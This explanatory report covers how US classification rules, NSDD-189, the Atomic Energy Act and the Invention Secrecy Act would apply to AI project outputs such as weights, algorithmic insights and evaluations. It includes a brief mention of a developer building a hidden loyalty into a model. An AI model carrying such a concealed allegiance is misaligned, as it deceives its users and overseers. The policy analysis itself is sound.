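# Drawing the line between classified work and open fundamental research in AI

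## Classified, controlled and open work in an AI project

A government that runs or closely directs an AI project has to decide who may see what the project produces. In practice, an official sorts each item as secret, restricted or public. The items include trained models, training code, test results, data centre plans and memos about failed experiments. In the United States, "secret" here means classified information, which only approved people may see. "Restricted" mostly means controlled unclassified information, which agencies protect but do not classify. The project may publish the rest, and a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, favours publishing fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily share.

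The choice became practical in June 2026, when President Trump told agencies in *Executive Order 14409* (2026) to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. In December, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post).

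### How classification works

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, sets three levels of classification based on the harm an official expects from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Damage here means harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, so a company's lost profits do not count by themselves. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

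The order does not define the difference between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage. Suppose a project has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the control systems of power grids. An official might classify the model as Top Secret, reasoning that a hostile state could use a stolen copy within days. Two sensible officials could disagree about whether the wiring plan of the building that houses the model should be Secret or only Confidential. If there is significant doubt about the level, the order requires the lower one. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, has recommended simplifying it by abolishing Confidential, the lowest level, partly because many close US allies use only two levels.

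Few people have the power to decide for the first time that an item of information is classified. Those who do are called original classification authorities. They are the President, the Vice President, agency heads whom the President designates, and officials who hold the power by written delegation. There were 2,362 of them in fiscal year 2011, then the lowest number on record, according to a news release that infoDOCKET ran as *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012).

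Everyone else applies classification decisions that these officials have already made. Suppose one of the officials makes an original classification by deciding that a model's score on a test of breaking into computer networks is Secret. If an engineer later quotes the score in a progress memo, she marks the memo Secret, lists her source and copies the date on which the secrecy lapses. This is derivative classification, and it doesn't require her to judge whether the score could hurt anybody. According to ISOO, anyone with a clearance and access to classified information as part of the job has the authority to do it. She would usually work from a security classification guide, which lists item by item what is classified in a programme.

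The wording of the first decision therefore matters a great deal. If the official wrote "evaluation results" but meant only one score, thousands of later documents would repeat the mistake, even though each was marked correctly according to that wording.

Research also produces results that no classification guide covers. When an employee, contractor or grant-holder without original classification authority produces information they believe should be classified, Obama's order requires them to protect it as if it were classified and send it promptly to the agency with the relevant expertise. The agency then has 30 days to decide. An AI project can run many experiments in that time, so cases awaiting a decision could pile up.

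A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which is a determination within the executive branch that he or she requires the specific information to perform or assist in a governmental function. A cleared researcher who tests finished models is therefore not automatically entitled to see how the project trained them. The need-to-know rule also hinders outside review, because a professor who wants to check the project's safety argument out of scientific curiosity is not performing a governmental function and cannot get access unless an agency enlists her.

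Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. ISOO oversees the CUI programme, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. Restricted Data is nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

### What the project produces

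An AI project consists of a very large number of computers running experiments and a much smaller number of people debating which experiment to run next. It produces files, ideas that a person can carry in memory, and findings, which are facts the project had to do work to learn. The law does not distinguish between the three. Obama's classification order defines information as any knowledge that can be communicated, regardless of its physical form, provided the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. In practice, however, keeping something secret is different for each kind.

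The model weights are the clearest example of a file. They are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they are what the project has paid for. RAND, a US research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A thief who copies the file and has suitable computers can skip the training. But the file is so large that limiting outgoing data can make it slow to steal. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong for developing AI under a US–China agreement, would cap the data leaving a research data centre at roughly one megabyte per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes in total, would take about 23 days to copy out.

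Training data are also files, and a project can secure them in much the same way. The recipe is harder to keep secret, because a researcher can remember the sources and their proportions. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, described in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, found that the whole industry is already opaque about its training data and the computing power it uses for training.

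Code is hard to keep secret because it is small, developers need it on their own machines, and anyone who reads it learns how the system works. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* therefore opens code to anyone who asks for it, along with prompts and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It keeps weights closed, as well as activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works), some datasets and some training settings.

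Algorithmic insights are the ideas behind the code, about a model's design, training and data, that make it better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such ideas halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, almost a threefold gain each year. According to the report, insights are hard to guard because they turn up in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives, whereas weights can sit on a few secured servers. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at somebody's screen can be enough to pass one on. A cap on outgoing data that makes copying the weights take weeks would let those few lines through in a fraction of a second.

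Securing the weights does not fully protect the insights either, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, someone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Knowledge of what does not work is also valuable, since a rival who learns that an approach fails saves the months it would have taken to find out. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, includes such knowledge among the things an AI company may legally treat as a trade secret.

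Security measures include guards, locks, network layout, monitoring and the vetting of staff. Documents detailing these measures at a particular site are obvious candidates for secrecy, but the general principles need not be secret. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is a public design for a facility meant to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services, and it goes into as much detail as the hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A reader can learn from it how such a facility should work without learning the weaknesses of a real one.

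Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. A single evaluation contains a file (the test questions), an idea (the method) and a finding (the result). The questions need some protection, because a model that has trained on them will score well without having the ability being tested. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient test whose method a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone, so its inventor could not describe it in public at all.

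A finding that took months to reach can be repeated in one sentence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives an example from the development of the atomic bomb, taken from a history of classification by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a paper reporting how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding that one number may have changed the course of the German programme, but this also depended on luck, since a finding stays secret only until somebody else makes the same measurement correctly.

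Safety research consists largely of findings and the methods for getting them. It covers how to make models do what their developers intend and how to notice when they don't. A safety case combines such findings into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The document is easy to keep secret, but the argument improves when people who did not write it look for flaws. Incident reports are also findings, and they record what went wrong, whether a model misbehaved or an intruder got in. Until the project has fixed the fault, anyone who reads the report can learn how to exploit it.

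### The two errors

An official sorting this list can make a mistake by releasing something that helps an adversary or by hiding something that scientists and overseers need. Under Obama's order, government staff and contractors face sanctions if they knowingly, wilfully or negligently disclose properly classified information or classify information in violation of the order. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it should be classified at all. They still face more pressure to avoid leaks than to avoid excessive secrecy, because a leak can be dated and usually traced to someone, while nobody can identify a study that a university never ran because the data were secret.

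The second error does not require bad faith. Hattingh examined four state bills, as they stood in September 2025, that would have required AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The bills let developers redact trade secrets and included no procedure for contesting the redactions. He points out that a company could comply fully and still publish a document that did not let anyone tell how dangerous its model was. Hattingh writes about commercial secrecy, but classification can make a safety report just as uninformative, and outsiders have even less chance of seeing what was removed.

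People disagree about how to weigh one error against the other. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares the risk that published algorithms will help covert AI projects with the risk that governments will regulate badly because too few people can examine the evidence. It judges bad regulation the greater worry and recommends making nearly everything public except the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees that the public has an interest in knowing how developers train systems that governments and armies may come to depend on. Full openness would make it much harder for a company to build in a hidden loyalty to itself. But it would also destroy very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the US lead over China, so the METR writer expects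 more limited transparency, with outside auditors inspecting the work. Both positions depend on guesses about how much a rival would gain, which neither writer can test.

Sometimes publishing a finding and classifying it could each be a mistake. For example, the finding that a certain model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen shows a hostile government which model is worth stealing, but it may also be the most important fact about the project for a legislator. The official can compare how reversible each mistake is. Nobody can recall model weights once other people have copies. The government can release a wrongly classified safety case later, but by then it may have deployed the model based on a flawed argument.

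## Checking whether the government can classify the work

Before deciding whether an AI result should be secret, an official has to check that the government has the power to classify it. The government can usually classify a result from a government laboratory, but usually not one that a private company got with its own money and staff, however dangerous the result may be.

Presidents set almost all classification rules, with the main exception being those for nuclear weapons information, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The appeal procedures in the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (August 17, 2026) were still based on President Obama's 2009 order. A president can replace the rules by signing a new order, as Obama did when he revoked President Clinton's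 1995 order.

### The four conditions

Obama's order allows an original classification only if four conditions all hold:

1. An original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight listed categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

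The categories of information that the government can classify cover almost everything an AI project does. They are military plans and weapons; information from foreign governments; intelligence and cryptology; foreign relations; the safeguarding of nuclear materials; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations; weapons of mass destruction; and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. The last category could include almost any useful advance in computing, and an official who wanted to classify a training method would probably try it first.

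The damage condition takes more thought, because an official has to describe the damage. A description might say that a hostile service could use the method to find flaws in power-grid controllers in days instead of months. Saying only that China would benefit is hardly enough. Under the order, officials must consider the information's value, utility and provenance, so it matters whether the rival already has the method. But the order sets no standard of proof, so a confident official could satisfy the condition with a plausible paragraph.

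Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. The competition rule could matter in a project with several corporate partners, because an official could not classify a training method just to keep one American company ahead of another.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security, but it does not define basic research. A proof about why large neural networks perform well on data they have never seen looks like basic science. If the same proof shows engineers how to train a code-breaking model with a tenth of the chips, an official could argue that it clearly relates to national security. The rule protects AI researchers less than it protects astronomers, for example, because a theoretical result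 in AI can become a working product within weeks.

Clinton's order barred officials from classifying information in cases of significant doubt. President George W. Bush dropped that rule in 2003 and Obama restored it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The rule creates no right that a court can review. A cleared researcher who thinks an official ignored it can challenge the decision inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of senior officials. That panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

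### How private research comes under the test

Work must meet all four conditions to be classified, and the work of a laboratory that pays its own researchers and uses its own computers fails the second. An official therefore has no power to classify it, even if the official is right that publication would be a disaster. The laboratory can choose to keep its discovery as a trade secret.

A contract can allow the government to classify a company's work. If the Defense Department pays a company to build a model that finds software flaws, the company produces the results for the government, even though its own engineers do the work in its own building. Cases are harder when commercial and contract work overlap, such as when engineers discover an improvement during a commercial training run and then use it in the defence model. The order has no rule for dividing such work, so the parties have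 to specify in the contract which results count as the government's.

It is less clear whether the government can classify work done in looser partnerships. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If government testers find during that month that a model can shut down a water plant, their report is government information and an official can classify it, but the model still belongs to the company.

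A copy of the model on a government server might count as being under government control. Obama's order defines 47 terms but not "control". The natural reading is that the government controls information when it has the authority to decide who sees it, and a tester with a borrowed copy doesn't have that authority. Officials with power over a model's release might claim that they also control the developer's research notes. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's AI framework as de facto licensing of models. In October, the administration had still not released the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers. Power to delay a product's release is different from power over research notes, but only an access agreement that says so would rule out the officials' claim.

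Nationalisation would satisfy the second condition by making the government the owner. Officials could then classify the company's old notebooks as well as its new results, provided each item met the other conditions. They could not recall papers the company had already published.

### Two statutes that cover private work

The Atomic Energy Act applies even to information that the government neither owns nor paid for. Its category of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Mark and Scher explain that no official has to decide to classify this information, which is why lawyers call it "born secret", and that the rule applies to university researchers too. The Act makes it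 a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

Most AI research falls outside that definition, but a model's answers may fall within it. If a student used a chatbot to work out an unpublished design feature of a hydrogen bomb, the Act's wording would cover the answer on the student's laptop. A company that tests how well its model answers questions about nuclear weapons could also produce Restricted Data by accident.

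The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on inventions through the patent system. The Commissioner of Patents shows an application to the defence agencies if its disclosure might be harmful, even when the government has no stake in the invention, according to PolicyRisk's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Withholding of Patent*. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, explains that the Patent Office then withholds the patent and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order. An order normally lasts a year, and agencies can renew it. In a declared national emergency, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends, according to FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions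 and withholding of patent*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 of these orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Navy sponsored 168 of them, the Air Force 113, and the NSA two. The number in effect rose again in fiscal 2025, to 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law.

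Few of the new orders apply to private inventors who had no government support. The Patent Office calls these "John Doe" orders and issued 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and, according to the same video, 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect because they silence private citizens and businesses in advance. As of 2013, nobody seemed to have challenged one in court (Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

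The Act applies only when someone files a patent application. If an AI company keeps a new training method as a trade secret or posts it online, the Patent Office has nothing to act on. The Act is therefore a weak tool for controlling algorithmic insights, which companies can use without patenting them.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has tested the born-secret rule against a publisher only once. In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, the journalist and anti-nuclear activist who wrote it, had pieced together the working principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was shutting citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

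The Department of Energy claimed that the article contained Restricted Data. It argued that the Act covers such information wherever it comes from, so it didn't matter that Morland had never had secret documents. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case went on.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb can't be built at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could help bring about a nuclear war that would make freedom of speech worthless.

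The ban lasted about six months. In September, another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. There was no longer a secret to protect, so the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction.

No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret, or whether it matters that he drew them from public sources. Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts. The order against *The Progressive* also did not stop Hansen, which shows how little an injunction can do once several people are close to the same answer. In AI, competing laboratories often work on the same problem at the same time, so the government might have to sue several of them at once and would first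 have to know which ones.

### What the First Amendment allows

Warren's injunction was a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The documents were marked classified, but the markings did not bind the newspapers, so the government needed a court order, which the Supreme Court refused to allow.

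Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying private AI research would run into the same doctrine. They think the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They treat this as the Supreme Court's test, though the phrase comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Stewart that only one other justice joined. The Court's short opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. But Warren applied Stewart's wording in 1979, so it is a reasonable guide to what another judge would require.

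Some AI research might qualify for classification. A tested recipe for a dangerous pathogen, worked out by a model, would come close because a reader could act on it immediately. A method that halves the cost of training would probably not qualify, because someone else would have to adopt it, train a model and then misuse that model before anyone was harmed. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but did not yet have comparable evidence of destruction by AI.

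The type of information also matters. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but probably not model weights, which instruct machines and aren't used to convey ideas between people. They rely mainly on lower-court cases about encryption code, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. If they are right, the government has the most legal room to restrict weights, which are also easier to guard, and the least to restrict ideas. They expect academic work to get more protection than commercial work.

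They also think the government could more easily defend a licence for releasing models than a ban on publishing research. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. The harm can also be less certain than a ban would require. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training two designated terrorist organisations in conflict resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Such a licence would restrict the model's release but leave its developers free to describe how they built it.

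### An AI version of Restricted Data

An agency would need a new law to classify private AI research, because no current law gives it that power. The Supreme Court expects Congress to authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such a law, though they do not specifically endorse passing one. Such a law is attractive because a company can now discover a far cheaper way to train dangerous models and publish it the same day, and no official could classify any of it.

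The analogy with atomic weapons is weakest when it comes to defining what the law would cover. Atomic weapons and special nuclear material are fairly distinct subjects, and a physicist can usually tell when she is working on them. But a better training method may improve a code-breaking model, a translation service and a tool for reading X-rays. A law that made such methods secret as soon as they were created would cover much of what computer scientists publish, while a law limited to methods useful only for weapons would miss most of what worries its supporters. Researchers would also have to judge, before any official had looked at the work, whether they had created a state secret.

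Secrecy would also be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the barriers to AI development are much lower, which makes secrecy harder to monitor. They take this as a reason for a robust classification scheme, but it could equally mean that such a scheme would burden law-abiding laboratories while the ideas spread anyway.

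An AI law would also need to keep up with the research. Under ordinary procedure, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version can spend another 90 days in review. These steps could take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. According to an estimate that RAND cites, it used to take about that long for better algorithms to halve the computing power a language model needed. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. This would avoid the delay but also remove the main chance for outside scientists to point out that a definition is too broad.

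Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants a classification statute for the opposite reason. She argues that leaving the rules to the executive branch has produced too many secrets, and she wants Congress to define "damage to the national security" more strictly. A law on AI could combine the two aims by requiring an official to issue a written order about a specific result, with an expiry date and a quick appeal to a judge. Such a law would be closer to the Invention Secrecy Act than to the rules for Restricted Data, though it wouldn't depend on a patent application. It would still be a prior restraint, but researchers would know what they may not publish, and a court would have a specific order to review.

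### One discovery in three settings

In the first setting, a private laboratory uses its own money to discover a training method that makes a model much better at finding unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. The government doesn't own the method, didn't commission it and doesn't control it, so no official can classify it. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply, and the Invention Secrecy Act matters only if the laboratory seeks a patent. Officials can offer the laboratory a contract or ask it not to publish. If they sue to stop publication, they have to persuade a judge that it would do direct and immediate harm, and the laboratory can reply that a training method does nothing until somebody trains a model with it. If the laboratory briefs the government in confidence, an official could classify the government's own assessment of the danger, but the laboratory's research notes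 would not become government information.

In the second setting, the same laboratory makes the discovery under a defence contract for this kind of model, so it has produced the method for the government. If its staff believe that the method needs classifying, they have to refer it to the agency for a decision. The method fits the category for scientific and technological matters, and the official can cite power cuts as the damage. The laboratory's best objection would be that its engineers had the method working before the contract began. If its notebooks show this, it can argue that it produced only the later, adapted version for the government.

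In the third setting, government scientists make the discovery inside a government project. The government clearly owns the result, but an official still has to find a category that covers it, describe the damage disclosure would cause and consider whether it is basic research. The official might classify the version tuned to power-station software and leave the underlying mathematics open. If a private laboratory then found the whole method independently and published it, nobody could classify that publication. The project would have to reconsider its own classification, because Obama's order requires declassification as soon as information no longer meets the standards for classification.

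## Deciding whether work is fundamental research under NSDD-189

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) may discourage an official from classifying a result even when the official has the power to do so. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research. It says the results should stay open, and that an agency that needs to control them for national security should classify them instead of inventing a lesser restriction. The official therefore has to decide whether a piece of AI work is fundamental research, preferably before anyone starts it.

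### The Soviet technology scare

In the early 1980s, officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academies panel, chaired by Cornell president emeritus Dale Corson, to study whether scientific communication needed tighter controls. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, confirmed that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and that a significant part of it had damaged national security. But the panel was confident that open science had caused fewer of the significant losses than equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. It saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss.

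A weapons designer who takes an idea from a journal leaves less evidence than a smuggler does, so the lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring. The panel also relied on the fact that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy cut them off from the Soviet scientists who read American journals, so a new finding might take a long time to reach a weapon. An AI company in Beijing, by contrast, can try out a training method the same week it is published.

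The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill of getting something to work, and especially about the "recipe" for manufacturing a product. It thought people rarely pick up such skill from writing or a short conversation, because learning it takes long hands-on experience. The panel was therefore more concerned about a foreign visitor joining a microelectronics project for a year than about the project's papers. This distinction is less clear in AI, where researchers often publish code with their papers and the code contains much of the recipe.

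The panel recommended leaving university research completely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing fast, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
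- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made immune proteins) was moving quickly in 1982, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was a mature field that changed slowly. The panel wanted no controls on either field. Parts of microelectronics were the most likely to meet every criterion.

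The National Academies panel thought an agency should consider classifying government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. That left a small grey area of research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification. The panel would have let agencies write limited restrictions on such research into the agreement. Agencies could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part directly and could ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

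The White House at first planned a policy for this middle category. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a White House study directive with the same title as Corson's report, ordered an interagency group to review how to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. The review was to cover contract restrictions and visa denials, and a report was due by March 1983. The policy Reagan issued in September 1985 contained no middle category.

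### What the directive requires

NSDD-189, the White House's 1985 *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

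NSDD-189 defines fundamental research partly by whether researchers usually publish and share results of that kind, so the danger of a particular result doesn't by itself determine whether the work qualifies. The definition includes applied research, which makes it broader than the "basic scientific research" that Obama's classification order protects. For example, a study of how to make language models refuse harmful requests is applied work, but it can still be fundamental research.

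Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", but the directive has no test for what is possible. An official starts with a presumption of openness and has to use their own judgment to decide when national security outweighs it.

When national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. An agency worried about a university's AI paper can classify it, if the paper meets the conditions in Obama's order, or leave it alone. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the agency can't make the professor clear every draft with a programme manager as a precaution. The rule makes control harder to impose, because a vague worry about a paper would not meet the conditions for classification.

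An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, so a university can turn down classified work, as most did in Corson's time. The agency must also review its awards periodically, so a project that starts as open research may later be classified.

Some agencies are poorly equipped to carry out these duties. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026) draws on his time as a research security official in the White House science office. He reports that nobody at NSF or the National Institutes of Health has original classification authority at the Secret or Top Secret level. These agencies can refer a worrying result to another agency, but people have told Donovan that such reviews almost never happen. An NSF-funded AI project may therefore be open because nobody with the authority to classify it has reviewed it.

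### The exception for statutes

The directive ends by forbidding restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Scientists soon disagreed about how much restriction this exception allowed.

Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed NSDD-189 in a November 1985 column for the American Institute of Physics, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. He described classification as a clear-cut way for an agency to restrict university research. He considered the laws on exports of arms and on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses a "more subtle" way, which needed watching because officials were still redrafting some of the rules under them.

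The 1986 article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the phrase a loophole. It cited the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws Congress had passed expressly for that purpose, and it did not mention any need to preserve openness or to use those laws cautiously.

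Some exception was unavoidable, since a president can't cancel an act of Congress by signing a directive. The word "expressly" in the memorandum limits that exception, so an agency could not restrict AI papers under a general law about managing its own affairs. The critics' fear about export controls mostly did not come true. According to Donovan, those rules have generally remained consistent with the directive, and they contain their own exclusion for fundamental research.

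The exception has grown in other ways. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum from the under secretary for acquisition, ruled out restrictions on unclassified fundamental research except those required by "statute, regulation, or Executive Order". Reagan's directive mentioned only statutes. Under the wider wording, a president could create a new restriction on AI research without asking Congress, and the department could enforce it while still claiming to follow NSDD-189.

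### How later governments have applied it

Because Reagan had described the directive as the policy of "this Administration", scientists had reason to ask whether it still applied after he left office. In the *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), President George W. Bush's national security adviser replied to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary who had passed on a policy council's concerns about export controls. She called the link between the free exchange of ideas and national security undeniable. The administration was about to review its export controls, and Rice wrote that NSDD-189 would remain in effect "in the interim". Universities sometimes present this as a stronger promise than it was, though the policy did continue. Shea (2003), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for Congress written 14 months later, still described classification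 as the federal method for limiting the spread of fundamental research.

The 2008 Defense Department memorandum made the definition easier to apply by tying it to budget categories. Research paid for from the basic research budget counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Research paid for from the applied research budget counts only if a university does it on campus. In rare cases, applied campus research is excepted because it is very likely to disclose how a military system performs or to disclose a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defence. The restrictions must then be recorded in the contract or grant. Heads of the military departments and defence agencies must review these exceptions and may not delegate the review.

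The memorandum also called classification the "only" appropriate mechanism of control, a word that does not appear in Reagan's directive. The department issued another memorandum on fundamental research in 2010. COGR, an association of research institutions, published slides quoting a finding that the government officially reaffirmed NSDD-189 in 2001 and 2010.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) for NSF. By then the worry was China, particularly researchers who took American grants while hiding ties to Chinese institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON found enough verified cases to be concerned but thought it neither feasible nor desirable to control fundamental research beyond what NSDD-189 allows. It wanted institutions to treat hidden ties as a problem of research integrity. A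 later JASON study reaffirmed these conclusions, although the slides that report this also list the shrinking distance between academic research and its applications as one of the things that had changed.

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) followed in January 2021. It directs agencies to find out who is doing the research they fund, mainly by requiring people with significant influence over the research to disclose information that could reveal conflicts of interest or commitment. It does not make the results secret. Donovan objects that this protects the government's money but leaves the idea with the rejected applicant, who is free to take it to another country. His example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies and who went on to build China's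 missile programme. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that excluding a person may not protect their ideas.

The policy tightened further in 2026, again by restricting partners and funding. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) describes a Pentagon memorandum that bars funding to listed Chinese military companies and to entities with a documented history of stealing intellectual property. The memorandum also requires annual spot checks of at least a quarter of ordinary fundamental research awards, and of every award that already has security conditions. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. NSF dropped some of its most controversial proposed grant rules, but research groups were still asking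 it in December to refine its limits on international collaboration, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

It is debatable whether such measures comply with NSDD-189, which forbids restrictions on the "conduct" of research as well as on its publication. An agency that makes a university drop a foreign partner to keep a grant is affecting how the research gets done, though the agency can say that it is only choosing whom to fund. Congress has settled part of the question for defence money, because the directive makes an exception for restrictions set by statute. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for fiscal 2025 prohibits funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities.

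Trump does not appear to have rescinded Reagan's NSDD-189. His administration's research security plans, in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), build on NSPM-33 and do not cite NSDD-189. In them, the administration praises an open research environment but promises more vetting and monitoring of the people in it.

### Which AI research the definition covers

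The rule against restricting unclassified research protects work only if it is fundamental, federally funded, and carried out by a college, university or laboratory. The term "laboratories" is imprecise, but Branscomb thought the rule covered, in principle, open work in national laboratories and nonproprietary work in corporate ones. The Defense Department's budget rule is consistent with his view for companies that do basic research for the department.

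Much frontier AI research does not meet NSDD-189's funding condition, because companies develop their most capable models with their own money. The directive therefore has no bearing on whether that work can be classified. The work is still no easier to classify, because the conditions in Obama's order apply to it anyway.

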